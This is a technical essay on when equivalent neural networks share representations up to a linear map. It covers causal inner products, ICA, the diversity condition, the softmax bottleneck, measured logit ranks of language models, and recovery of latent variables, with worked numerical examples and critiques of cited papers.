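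Equivalent models agree on both quantities. In moving from model 1 to model 2, Σ′ becomes A⁻ᵀΣ′A⁻¹, and these factors cancel the A's in the embeddings. More directly, f(x₁)ᵀΣf(x₂) is the covariance, across the vocabulary, between the logits for x₁ and x₂, so the corresponding cosine is their correlation. For the two inputs above, the logits (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, −1) have a correlation of −0.33. This is the causal cosine in both models, whereas the ordinary cosines were 0 and 0.71.

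*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same construction as a change of coordinates that applies one matrix to the centred unembeddings and its inverse transpose to the embeddings. This selects, from all the linearly equivalent versions of a model, one whose unembeddings are "white", meaning that they have equal variance in every direction. Such versions differ only by rotations and reflections.

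Invariance alone doesn't determine this metric. Weighting tokens by frequency, for example, would give a different Σ on which equivalent models would also agree. Park and colleagues justify their choice by also assuming that, for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, the scores for two separable concepts are independent. Their argument still fixes the metric only up to a separate scale for each concept, and they choose the simplest option.

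Their experiments with LLaMA-2 support the idea that the choice of inner product matters, but orthogonality is weak evidence that this one is right. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) reports that the predicted orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are already nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about ±0.016. Whitening adds to the effect. In a classifier with four labels and three dimensions, for example, whitening always turns the unembeddings into the corners of a regular tetrahedron, whose opposite edges are perpendicular. The difference between cat and dog would then be orthogonal to the difference between truck and boat, whatever the classifier had learned. The effect is less extreme in a language model, which has many more tokens than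 dimensions, but an experiment still needs to rule it out as the explanation.

### Normalising the last layer

Many networks rescale their final vector to a fixed length. Suppose two equivalent models both do this, with length 1. Then f′(x) and Af′(x) both have length 1 for every input, which gives

f′(x)ᵀ(AᵀA − I)f′(x) = 0

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix in brackets is symmetric, so it has d(d + 1)/2 unknown entries, and each input supplies one linear equation for them. If enough inputs supply independent equations, the only solution is AᵀA = I, and A is a rotation or a reflection. All cosines and distances between embeddings then agree. Models 1 and 2 can't both be of this kind, because (1, 2) and (2, −1) have equal lengths but (4, 2) and (3, −1) don't.

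The richness condition here is that the sphere is the only ellipsoid or similar surface centred at the origin that passes through all the embeddings. This is stronger than requiring the embeddings to span the space. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026), a reply to Steck and colleagues, claims that embeddings on a sphere allow no rescaling of the coordinates unless they lie in a smaller subspace. But the proof assumes that every term of a sum is zero when only the total has to be. The four points (±0.71, ±0.71) span the plane, yet multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 moves them to (±0.87, ±0.5), which are still at distance 1 from the origin. This changes the cosine between two of the points from 0 to 0.5. A fifth point at (1, 0) would rule out this rescaling.

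Bouhsine is right that the normalisation has to happen during training, as it does in contrastive models such as CLIP. Normalising the embeddings afterwards doesn't help, because the uneven stretching has already changed their directions.

Language models usually normalise the representation before applying the unembedding matrix, but they also multiply each normalised coordinate by a learned number. We could double one of these multipliers and halve the same coordinate of every unembedding without changing any prediction. So under the richness condition, two models that make the same predictions must have the same cosines between representations before this scaling, but not necessarily after it.

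Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, studied how this affects the outputs. The unembedding matrix stretches and rotates the sphere, so the logits lie on a high-dimensional ellipse. If a bias is allowed, about d(d + 3)/2 outputs in general position are needed to determine the ellipse, or 8,394,752 for a width of d = 4,096. That many distinct text inputs are easy to find. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse accurately from the outputs of a small model of width 64, which suggests that the model's embeddings were varied enough to meet the condition.

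They also tested outputs from four open language models, including Olmo 2, against each model's ellipse. The outputs fitted the ellipse of the model that produced them better than any other, by several orders of magnitude. The test could distinguish the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint just before it. Models with exactly equal predictions would share an ellipse, so even these two versions don't satisfy the theorem's premise exactly.

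### Independent component analysis after training

After normalisation, a rotation still mixes the coordinates, so we can't compare single coordinates between models. Nelson and colleagues propose removing this remaining freedom after training by whitening the embeddings and then applying linear ICA.

Suppose model 1's embeddings are the four corners of a square, (±1, ±1), all equally common. Whitening leaves them unchanged. Model 2's embeddings are the corners of a parallelogram, (3, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−3, −1). Whitening turns this back into a square, tilted by about 18 degrees. ICA then applies the rotation that makes the coordinates least like Gaussian variables. One measure of this is the average fourth power of a coordinate, which is 3 for a Gaussian variable with variance 1. It is 1.36 for the tilted square and 1 for the upright one, the furthest from 3 that any rotation achieves.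 ICA therefore recovers (±1, ±1) in both models, up to the order and signs of the coordinates.

Two models can agree in this way even if independent sources didn't generate the data. There must be one best rotation, apart from reordering and sign changes, and the algorithm must find it. The whitened embeddings therefore can't have a spherical Gaussian distribution, as in any use of ICA. The models must also receive the same distribution of inputs, because whitening depends on it.

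Nelson and colleagues show that when embeddings agree only up to a linear map and an error ε, the error after ICA is at most Kε + K′ε². K and K′ depend on the covariance of the embeddings and on the measure of non-Gaussianity. Whitening magnifies low-variance directions and any disagreement in them, so the guarantee may be weak when a few directions hold most of the variance. In their experiments on pretrained models, ICA removed much, but not all, of the linear ambiguity.

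ICA also makes cosines easier to interpret. A cosine is a sum of products, one for each coordinate of the normalised vectors. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, found that ICA gives embeddings sparse and more interpretable axes, so each product can represent a meaning that the two inputs share. The rotation that ICA chooses does not change the cosine, but the whitening does. Equivalent models give the same cosines when both are whitened in the same way, but whitening with the covariance of the embeddings generally gives different cosines from whitening with the covariance of the unembeddings.

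## The diversity condition and the softmax bottleneck

The identifiability theorem depends on the diversity condition, which comes in two versions. Roeder and colleagues require d pairs of labels whose differences g(a) − g(b) are linearly independent. Marconato and colleagues require the embeddings f(x) and the differences g₀(y) from a single reference label to each span all d dimensions. The requirement on the labels is the same in both versions, because g(a) − g(b) = g₀(a) − g₀(b), so the differences between pairs of labels span the same space as the differences from one reference label.

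*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter version, in which the differences f(x) − f(x₀) from a reference input must also span the space. Taken literally, this excludes GPT-2. Just before its unembedding matrix, GPT-2 normalises the representation so that the coordinates sum to zero, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number and adds a learned constant. The constants cancel in f(x) − f(x₀), so these differences lie in a space of d − 1 dimensions. The embeddings themselves can still span all d dimensions, because the constants generally move them out of that space. The theorem's proof uses only the embeddings themselves, so the weaker version is enough.

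### Counting labels

The difference g₀(y) is always zero for the reference label, so the k differences span at most k − 1 dimensions, and the condition can hold only if k ≥ d + 1. The table applies this bound to some familiar models. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are standard image classifiers, and ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Model | Width d | Labels k | Most dimensions the differences can span | Can the condition hold? |
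|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 768 | about 50,000 | 768 | yes |
| GPT-2, largest version | 1,600 | about 50,000 | 1,600 | yes |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | 512 | 1,000 | 512 | yes |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 2,048 | 1,000 | 999 | no |
| Ten-class classifier with 512 features | 512 | 10 | 9 | no |

At least 1,049 of ResNet-50's dimensions have no effect on its predictions, so the theorem doesn't cover this widely used image classifier. Appending the output biases to the unembeddings doesn't help, because 1,000 labels still give at most 999 linearly independent differences. Contrastive models rarely have this problem, because their candidate answers are images or pieces of text rather than a short fixed list.

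Nielsen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 easily satisfies the diversity condition because its vocabulary is large. A large enough vocabulary is necessary but not sufficient, since even fifty thousand vectors can all lie in a plane. Whether a trained model's vectors also span too few dimensions is an empirical question.

### Dimensions that no label uses

Suppose a cat-dog-truck classifier has d = 3, with unembeddings (1, 0, 0) for cat, (0, 1, 0) for dog and (0, 0, 0) for truck. The third coordinate of the embedding doesn't affect any logit. If two such networks have the same first two coordinates, but the third is the photograph's brightness b in one and b² in the other, they always make the same predictions.

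No linear map relates their embeddings, though. For example, three photographs may have brightness 1, 2 and 3 and share the first two embedding coordinates (1, 2). The first network represents them as (1, 2, 1), (1, 2, 2) and (1, 2, 3), so the first and last add up to twice the middle one. Any linear map would preserve this relation. The second network represents them as (1, 2, 1), (1, 2, 4) and (1, 2, 9), where the first and last add up to (2, 4, 10) but twice the middle one is (2, 4, 8). A linear probe can read off brightness exactly in the first network but not in the second.

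We can split f(x) into a part inside the span of the unembedding differences and a part orthogonal to it. The orthogonal part has a zero inner product with every g₀(y), so it can be any function of the input without changing the output distribution. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with two models that have the same output distribution, where embeddings that form a parallelogram in one model form a distorted figure in the other. The parts that affect the output are still linearly related. Marconato and colleagues call this relation extended linear equivalence, and it can also hold between models of different width.

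Training gives little reason to expect agreement in the unused part. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to an embedding is

Σ_y (p(y|x) − P(y|x)) g(y)

where p is the model's distribution and P the true one. The coefficients sum to zero, so we can replace g(y) by g₀(y) without changing the result. The gradient therefore lies in the span of the unembedding differences, and the loss never pushes an embedding directly in an unused direction. The contents of those directions depend on the initial weights, on the architecture and on side effects of changes in earlier layers. Two trained networks might still agree there, but the theorem doesn't explain why they would. This matters to anyone who reuses ResNet-50's features for a new task, since the new classifier usually reads all 2,048 coordinates.

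### Random initialisation and what training does to it

Roeder and colleagues call the condition mild for neural networks because the set of weights for which it fails has measure zero. The columns of the matrix G are d of the unembedding differences, and they are linearly dependent only when the determinant of G is zero. In two dimensions, this means the two vectors lie on exactly the same line. If the initial unembeddings are drawn from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, linear dependence has probability zero. The argument needs k ≥ d + 1, because with fewer labels there are fewer than d nonzero differences to choose from and the condition always fails.

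This establishes the condition for an untrained network. Roeder and colleagues extend it to "iterative weight updates" without a detailed argument, but the extension holds for finite training by gradient descent on a smooth loss. If the step size is small enough, each update is an invertible smooth function of the weights, so it cannot map a set of positive volume to a set of zero volume. Exact failure of the condition therefore still has probability zero after any finite number of steps.

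But the theorem is usually applied to networks at the minimum of the loss. Training may reach that minimum only in the limit, and a limit can lie in a set of zero volume. For example, if weight decay multiplies the weights by 0.999 at each step, a weight that the loss doesn't otherwise affect halves about every 693 steps, so it converges to zero without reaching it.

Problems also arise when the diversity condition barely holds. Suppose d = 2 and the unembedding differences are (1, 0) and (0, 0.01). The determinant isn't zero, so the condition holds. But if another model has the same unembeddings and its log-ratio for the second label differs by 0.05, its second embedding coordinate differs by 5. Real networks never agree exactly, so it matters how far G is from singular, and the measure-zero argument doesn't bound that distance.

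In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, a pattern they found when they kept training image classifiers long after the networks had classified every training image correctly. The embeddings of each class drew together towards a single point. With classes of equal size, these points approached the corners of a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. The unembeddings approached the same shape.

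A simplex with k corners spans k − 1 dimensions around its centre, which is the most that k labels allow. So this kind of collapse doesn't break the condition if the network has enough labels for its width. In the ten-class classifier with 512 features, the condition already fails, and complete collapse would leave no variation in the other 503 dimensions. Two collapsed networks would then agree on the training images after a shift, a rotation and a rescaling, even though the theorem doesn't apply to them. But we would learn very little from that agreement, because each training image's embedding would contain only its label, and a network trained on different photographs of the same ten classes would produce the same simplex. New images need not collapse so completely, and they can still differ in the unused dimensions.

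Language models have far more labels than dimensions, so they can't form this simplex. In 768 dimensions, a simplex has at most 769 corners. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) summarises what theory predicts for language models instead. In linear models with fixed embeddings, gradient descent fits the relative odds of the tokens that can follow a context, while the weights keep growing in a direction that separates those tokens from the rest. When the embeddings can also change, a low-rank part of the logits, which depends only on which tokens can follow, gradually dominates during training. The other directions become small in comparison, but they still matter for prediction, as the paper's title indicates.

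*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) cites a 2019 finding that training tends to gather the unembeddings of language models in a narrow cone. This need not violate the diversity condition. If the unembeddings gather because they share a large common vector, that vector cancels in the differences g₀(y), which can still point in every direction.

### The softmax bottleneck

Write the log-ratios log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) of a model as a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each label. Each entry equals f(x)ᵀg₀(y). If the columns of F are now the embeddings of all inputs, and the columns of G the differences for all labels, the log-ratio matrix is

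R = FᵀG

F and G have only d rows each, so the rank of R is at most d, regardless of the number of inputs and labels or the depth of the network. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) named this limit the softmax bottleneck in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. They used the matrix of log-probabilities, which can have rank d + 1 because each row also contains the logarithm of that input's denominator, a term that cancels when we take ratios.

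Let r be the rank of the log-ratio matrix of the true distribution. If d is less than r, no choice of weights can match the true distribution on every input, so the model family is misspecified. If d is at least r, a sufficiently flexible network can match it. Yang and colleagues state the threshold as the smallest rank of any matrix of logits that produces the true distribution. The log-ratio matrix attains this minimum because we can obtain it from any such matrix by subtracting the reference column from every column, which cannot raise the rank.

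A diverse model has a log-ratio matrix R of rank exactly d. Because the model is diverse, we can choose d inputs with independent embeddings and d labels with independent differences. The corresponding block of R is the product of two invertible d × d matrices, so it is invertible, and R has rank at least d. Conversely, if R has rank d, then F and G both have rank d, which is the diversity condition. We can therefore check the condition from a model's outputs alone if we know its width.

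Putting these facts together gives three cases:

| Width | Can the model match the true distribution? | Is a matching model diverse? |
|---|---|---|
| d < r | no | there is no matching model |
| d = r | yes, if the network is flexible enough | yes |
| d > r | yes, if the network is flexible enough | no, because its log-ratio matrix has rank r |

So two networks of the same width can both learn the true distribution and satisfy the theorem's condition only if d equals r. A wider network has extra dimensions, and the loss doesn't determine what they contain. Two narrower networks that make the same predictions are still linearly equivalent if one of them is diverse, but we can no longer argue that training leads them to the same predictions.

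For a classifier, r can't exceed k − 1. A ten-class classifier with nine features can therefore express any distribution that gives every class a positive probability. If it matches such a distribution and the true log-ratios vary in all nine dimensions, it also satisfies the diversity condition. Designers usually choose d for other reasons, such as accuracy and speed, so nothing ensures that d equals r.

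### A model that is too narrow

A small example shows all three cases. Three contexts are equally common, and one of three tokens follows each. The token probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in context 1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 in context 2, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 in context 3. With token 3 as the reference, and log 8 = 2.08, the rows of the log-ratio matrix are

(2.08, 0, 0), (0, 2.08, 0) and (−2.08, −2.08, 0).

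The last row is minus the sum of the other two, so r = 2. Models with d = 2 can match this distribution exactly, and all that do are linearly equivalent. Models with d = 3 can also match it, but they have a free dimension, like the brightness coordinate above.

With d = 1, each context has a single number f and each token a single number g, and the logits are their products. Adding a constant to every g doesn't change the predictions, so we can assume that the three values of g sum to zero. The true distribution stays the same if we move every context and every token one place along, from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Suppose that a model had this cyclic symmetry without predicting 1/3 for everything. Moving one place along would leave every product fg unchanged, so it would have to multiply every f by some constant c and every g by 1/c. Three moves lead back to the start, so c³ = 1, and the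 only real solution is c = 1. All values of g would then be equal and, since they sum to zero, they would all be zero, so the model would predict 1/3 for everything, which contradicts the assumption.

Predicting 1/3 everywhere gives an average loss of log 3 = 1.099. A model with g = (1, −1, 0) does better:

| Context | Embedding | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
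| 2 | −1.34 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Its average loss is 0.825, compared with 0.639 for the true distribution. It predicts two contexts fairly well and the third poorly. Numerically, no other choice of g in one dimension has a lower loss.

By symmetry, a model that predicts context 1 poorly instead, with embeddings 0, 1.34 and −1.34, has exactly the same loss. No linear map relates the two sets of embeddings, because multiplying 1.34, −1.34 and 0 by a single number cannot give 0, 1.34 and −1.34. Their correlation is −0.5, whereas linear equivalence would require 1 or −1. Both models satisfy the diversity condition and minimise the loss, but the theorem doesn't apply because their predictions differ, and more data would not make those predictions agree.

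An exact tie requires exact symmetry. If context 3 were slightly more common than the others, fitting it poorly would raise the loss slightly more, and the tie would break. But the model in the table would remain a local minimum with nearly the lowest loss, so training could still end there from some starting points.

### Measured ranks of trained models

For a single next token, the architecture limits the rank of a language model's log-ratio matrix to at most d. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for low rank in a matrix that the architecture doesn't limit in this way. Their matrix has a row for each piece of text and a column for each pairing of a possible continuation with a token that might follow it. Each entry is that token's centred logit after the text and the continuation. The network processes each combination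 of text and continuation separately, so the rank could be far higher than d.

Golowich and colleagues took up to 10,000 texts and as many continuations, and for most experiments kept 50 likely tokens after each continuation. For OLMo-7b, an open language model, the i-th largest singular value of the resulting matrix fell roughly in proportion to i^(−0.54). The exponent for an untrained OLMo-1b was only −0.37, and the low-rank structure appeared early in training. Golowich and colleagues point out that the squared singular values have a finite sum only if they decay faster than an exponent of −0.5 gives. A fixed number of dimensions then captures a given share of that sum, however large the matrix grows. That number can still be enormous when the exponent is close to −0.5. At −0.536, the more precise value for OLMo-7b, capturing 90 per cent of the summed squares of an unlimited matrix would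 take on the order of 10¹³ dimensions. The average KL divergence between the model and its low-rank approximation is a more relevant measure of error, and it also fell as a power of the rank, with little change as the matrix grew.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) turns this into a definition of approximate logit rank, which requires the entries to be close to those of a low-rank matrix only on average. The paper supports this definition with measurements on OLMo2-1b. Approximate low rank is compatible with the diversity condition, which requires only that no direction vanish completely. But it suggests that a few directions account for much of the variation in a model's outputs, which makes the remaining directions harder to compare between models.

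We can test the condition by counting the nonzero singular values of the next-token logits. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* as the first step of an attack that extracts the last layer of a commercial model through its public interface. They collected the logits for many random prompts and looked for the point where the singular values drop sharply to the level of rounding error.

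| Model | Width | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 |

Five of the six models have full rank to within the margin of error. The exception is the smallest GPT-2, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the model rather than to their method. So, to numerical precision, about 11 of its dimensions don't affect its predictions, and it fails the diversity condition despite its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Any model with the same predictions would still have to match it in the other 757 dimensions, up to a linear map.

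### The rank of language

Whether any of these models is well-specified depends on r, the rank for language itself, which nobody can measure directly. Yang and colleagues conjectured that r is high, perhaps as high as the vocabulary size. They argued in part that the next word depends on the context in very specific ways. For example, "north" often precedes "korea" in international news but seldom in a textbook on American history. They also built a model that averages several softmax distributions, which removes the limit on rank. On a standard benchmark, it reduced perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. This improvement is consistent with a bottleneck, but it may have other causes, because using a mixture changes more about a model than its rank.

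More recent evidence points the other way. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, counted which tokens follow each of about 84,000 pieces of text in the training data of the Pythia models. He then fitted these distributions with a softmax of rank 2,560, the width of Pythia-2.8B, with a free vector for every text and every token. The fit was far closer than that of any trained Pythia model, up to 12 billion parameters. Izzo concludes that the high-rank hypothesis doesn't hold for this sample, and that the models don't use all their expressive power. He leaves open whether the result would hold with many more texts, since training involves about 300 billion predictions.

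Even for this sample, the result doesn't establish that r is at most 2,560. Izzo measured the fit by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities. Lowering a token's probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ barely changes this distance, but it changes the log-ratio by 6.9. The rank depends on all the log-ratios, including those of very unlikely tokens.

Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token the right probability, to any precision, whatever the size of the vocabulary. We can see this by placing the unembeddings of all k tokens at different points on a circle around the origin. An embedding of length zero gives each token a probability of 1/k. As we lengthen the embedding in the direction of one token's unembedding, that token's probability rises continuously from 1/k towards 1. The most likely token always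 has a probability of at least 1/k, so some length gives the right value. The other tokens' probabilities will generally be wrong, so a narrow model can predict the most likely tokens very well and still be misspecified in the sense that matters for identifiability.

Width does affect training, though. Godey and Artzi trained eight language models with the same 4,096-dimensional transformer but restricted the rank of the last layer to values from 32 to 4,096. The loss improved with every increase in rank, and the highest-rank model matched the final loss of the lowest-rank model with about a sixteenth of the training data. They attribute this mainly to the gradient lost at the last layer. The error signal has one component for each token in the vocabulary, but only its projection onto d dimensions reaches the rest of the network. In several families of language models, this projection removes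 95 to 99 per cent of the signal's norm.

Results from these eight models can't distinguish the two explanations, because a low-rank layer limits both what a model can express and how much of the gradient can pass back through it. An experiment isolated the training problem by using an artificial language in which each text repeats one random symbol, so two dimensions are enough to predict it almost perfectly. A transformer of width 576 still had more trouble learning the language as the vocabulary grew from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols, until no learning rate in the tested range worked. A family can therefore contain models that fit the data arbitrarily well even if training finds none of them. Two real networks may both fall short of the best model for their width, possibly in different ways.

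All of this assumes that r exists, which requires every true probability to be positive, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. Yang and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, to allow for errors and flexibility in natural language. Counts from a corpus contain many zeros, but a softmax of any width can only approach a probability of zero, never reach it. If the probabilities in the three-context example were 1, 0 and 0 instead of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, a model with d = 2 could keep lowering its loss by lengthening its embeddings, without ever reaching the true distribution. No model would then minimize the loss, so the argument that two networks agree because they both minimize it would not apply.

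## From agreement between models to recovery of the data's latent variables

Two networks can have linearly equivalent representations that both distort the latent variable. Suppose people label photographs of a road sign "near" or "far". Let z be the sign's distance relative to some middle distance, and let the true log-odds of "far" be z³. Two one-dimensional networks that learn these probabilities might have f(x) = z³ and f′(x) = 2z³, which are linearly equivalent, as the theorem requires. But the first network maps signs at the evenly spaced distances 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 8 and 27, and no linear map makes the spacing even again.

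Both networks contain z³ because a model that has learned the true distribution P satisfies

f(x)ᵀg₀(y) = log P(y|x) − log P(y₀|x)

Under the diversity condition, every coordinate of f is therefore a fixed linear combination of d true log-ratios. The embedding is linear in the data's latent variables only if those log-ratios are too. That linearity has to come from an assumption about how the latent variables generated the data, because the theorem of Roeder and colleagues does not ensure it.

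### Clusters on a sphere

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, make such an assumption for classifiers. Their process first picks a class c, with all classes equally likely. It then draws a latent vector z from the unit sphere in d dimensions, with density

p(z|c) ∝ exp(κ v_cᵀz)

This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a round Gaussian confined to a sphere. The unit vector v_c is the centre of the class, and κ sets how tightly the class clusters around it. A continuous function maps z to the image x, and different latent vectors always give different images. The differences between the centres must span all d dimensions, so there must be at least d + 1 classes.

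The paper begins with DIET, a method that needs no human labels. DIET gives each training image its own label and trains a softmax classifier to recognise the image from altered copies, such as crops. Ordinary supervised classification is the same task with class labels instead of image labels. In both cases, by the theorem, a network of width d at the minimum loss has f(x) = Bz for some invertible matrix B. If DIET also fixes all embeddings and unembeddings at length 1, B is a rotation or a reflection.

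To see why, apply Bayes' rule. Because the classes are equally common,

P(c|x) = exp(κ v_cᵀz) / Σ_c′ exp(κ v_c′ᵀz)

This is the softmax formula, with z as the embedding and κv_c as the unembedding. We can therefore apply the linear identifiability theorem to a pair that consists of the trained network and the process itself. Taking the log-ratio of two classes a and b gives

f(x)ᵀ(g(a) − g(b)) = κ zᵀ(v_a − v_b)

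and d independent differences of this kind make f a linear function of z. Reizinger and colleagues use the Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology to show that the map is invertible, but the rank argument for two networks would also do, since the vectors z span the space. In DIET, the equation also forces all images of one class to have the same unembedding, because their latent vectors come from the same distribution.

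If a network is wider than the latent space, a linear probe can still recover z from the same equation, although the unused dimensions can contain anything.

### How well the latent variables come back

In simulations, Reizinger and colleagues generated data from known latent vectors z with a random invertible network and trained a second network to classify the data. They then fitted a linear map from the embeddings to the latent vectors and measured R², the share of the variance in z that the map explains on new data. The baseline for supervised learning had five latent dimensions, 100 classes and κ = 10.

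| Change from the baseline | R² (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8 |
| 10 latent dimensions | 97.2 |
| 20 latent dimensions | 82.1 |
| 10 classes | 97.5 |
| Tighter clusters (κ = 50) | 65.5 |
| Normal clusters | 99.6 |
| Laplace clusters | 85.4 |

The experiments with 20 dimensions and with tight clusters satisfy every assumption about the data-generating process, so the shortfall in recovery must come from training. When clusters barely overlap, coarse features already bring the loss close to its minimum, and the remaining gradient is small compared with the noise from sampling batches. Near-optimal cross-entropy may therefore not be enough to recover the latent variables. In the DIET experiments, larger batches improved recovery from tight clusters.

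Reizinger and colleagues count both normal and Laplace clusters as violations of their assumptions, yet only the Laplace clusters lower the score much. This may be because the log-ratios are still linear in z for normal clusters of equal variance, but not for Laplace clusters, whose log-density falls in proportion to the distance from the centre in each coordinate. In one dimension, with centres at −1 and 1 and a scale of 1, the log-ratio is |z + 1| − |z − 1|, which equals 2z between the centres but stays at 2 beyond z = 1. The classifier can therefore fit the class probabilities without distinguishing z = 1 from z = 5. This is consistent with a further experiment, in which scores rose as the researchers cut off more of the Laplace distribution's long tails.

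Recovery also barely suffered when up to 80 per cent of the labels were replaced with random ones. The paper's explanation, that symmetric noise shouldn't change the best logits, is wrong. With two classes, 80 per cent noise turns a probability of 0.9 into 0.58 and one of 0.99 into 0.598. The log-odds fall from 2.20 and 4.60 to 0.32 and 0.40, so they are no longer proportional to their old values, and the theorem doesn't predict the robustness observed.

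The next test used DisLib, a collection of image datasets with known factors such as an object's position and size. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 to classify each object by category, then predicted the other factors from its embeddings. In Shapes 3D, the correlation between predicted and true size was 0.99, compared with 0.21 from raw pixels. In MPI 3D real, a set of real photographs, the correlation for vertical position was 0.71, compared with 0.44 from raw pixels.

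The theorem probably does not explain these numbers. One of the sets, dSprites, contains each of three shapes at every combination of size, orientation and position. Position therefore has no bearing on the label, and three labels can constrain at most two dimensions anyway. Yet the correlation for both position coordinates was 0.99. The network must have kept position for some other reason, and raw pixels already gave 0.92. An untrained network would have been a useful comparison, but raw pixels are the only baseline in the DisLib results.

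The last test, on ImageNet-X, did include untrained networks. ImageNet-X adds human annotations to ImageNet photographs, marking how an image is unusual, such as being darker than is typical. Linear classifiers trained on the embeddings of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer predicted most of the 17 factors significantly better than chance. Some factors, including brightness, were also predictable from untrained networks or raw pixels. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that the 17 factors are probably not the true latent variables. The theorem predicts nearly perfect recovery of the true ones, so better-than-chance recovery of these factors is weak evidence for the theorem.

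### Checking the premises on photographs

| Premise | What it contributes | Can we check it on natural images? |
|---|---|---|
| Classes are equally common | removes class frequencies from Bayes' rule | yes, by counting |
| Differences between class centres span the latent space | supplies d independent equations | only in part: we can count classes, but don't know d |
| Clusters have the von Mises–Fisher shape | makes the log-ratios linear in z | not directly, because nobody observes z |
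| Different latent vectors give different images | lets a network compute z from x | not in general, though hidden objects give counterexamples |
| The network reaches the minimum loss | equates its probabilities with the true ones | no, because the true probabilities are unknown |

The first premise, equal class frequencies, is the easiest to drop, because unequal frequencies add a constant to each log-ratio, which an output bias can absorb. The clusters could also differ in concentration, since κ_a v_aᵀz − κ_b v_bᵀz is still linear in z, as the proof requires.

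The sphere is also a questionable choice because the possible orientations of a solid object form a space with a different shape, which Reizinger and colleagues name as a limitation. For DIET, they also assume that an altered copy of a dog photograph has no more in common with the original than any other dog photograph has. This seems wrong for crops. It also implies that all dog photographs should have the same unembedding after training, which we could test.

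### Discrete concepts behind text

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, propose that a set of discrete concepts c, such as topic or language, generates both the text so far, x, and the next token, y. The concepts may depend on each other in any way, and several combinations of concepts may produce the same text. But x and y must be independent given c, so c must capture everything in x that helps to predict y. If a story has just introduced someone called Zelda, her name is more likely to come next, so c would have to include the name itself. The concepts may therefore need to be far more detailed than the ones people usually have in mind.

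The claim is that a language model's embeddings are approximately

f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c|x)]_c + b

where the vector in brackets has one entry for every combination of concept values. To derive it, start from Bayes' rule, which gives p(y|x) = p(y|c) p(c|x) / p(c|x,y) for any c. Taking logarithms, averaging over c with weights p(c|y), and subtracting the same expression for y₀ leads to

f(x)ᵀg₀(y) = Σ_c [p(c|y) − p(c|y₀)] log p(c|x) + b(y) − h(x,y)

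Here b(y) doesn't depend on the text, and h(x,y) collects the terms that contain log p(c|x,y) or log p(c|x,y₀). The diversity condition guarantees d tokens whose equations we can stack and invert, which gives the claimed formula plus an error from h.

To make this error small, Liu and colleagues consider the limit in which a text and its next token almost determine the concepts, and add two conditions on the d tokens. The distribution p(c|y) must be close to p(c|y₀) and get closer as the limit is approached. The values of log p(c|x,y) and log p(c|x,y₀) may also differ by at most δ, which goes to zero as well.

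The condition on δ undermines the result. By Bayes' rule,

log p(c|x,y) − log p(c|x,y₀) = log [p(y|c)/p(y₀|c)] − log [p(y|x)/p(y₀|x)]

The first term on the right is the same for every text, so if the whole expression always stays within δ of zero, the second term can vary by at most 2δ between texts. But the second term is f(x)ᵀg₀(y), the quantity the theorem is meant to approximate, so tightening the error bound also shrinks the variation we want to explain. Liu and colleagues describe the condition as covering only the concept values relevant to the text and token. That condition would be milder, but it doesn't bound h(x,y), which includes every combination of concepts that can produce the token.

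For example, suppose there are two equally common topics, sport and politics, and two tokens, "goal" and "vote". "Goal" has probability 0.9 in texts about sport and 0.1 in texts about politics, and "vote" has the reverse probabilities.

| Probability that the text is about sport | Log-odds of the topic | Log-odds of "goal" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 |
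| 0.999 | 6.91 | 2.19 |

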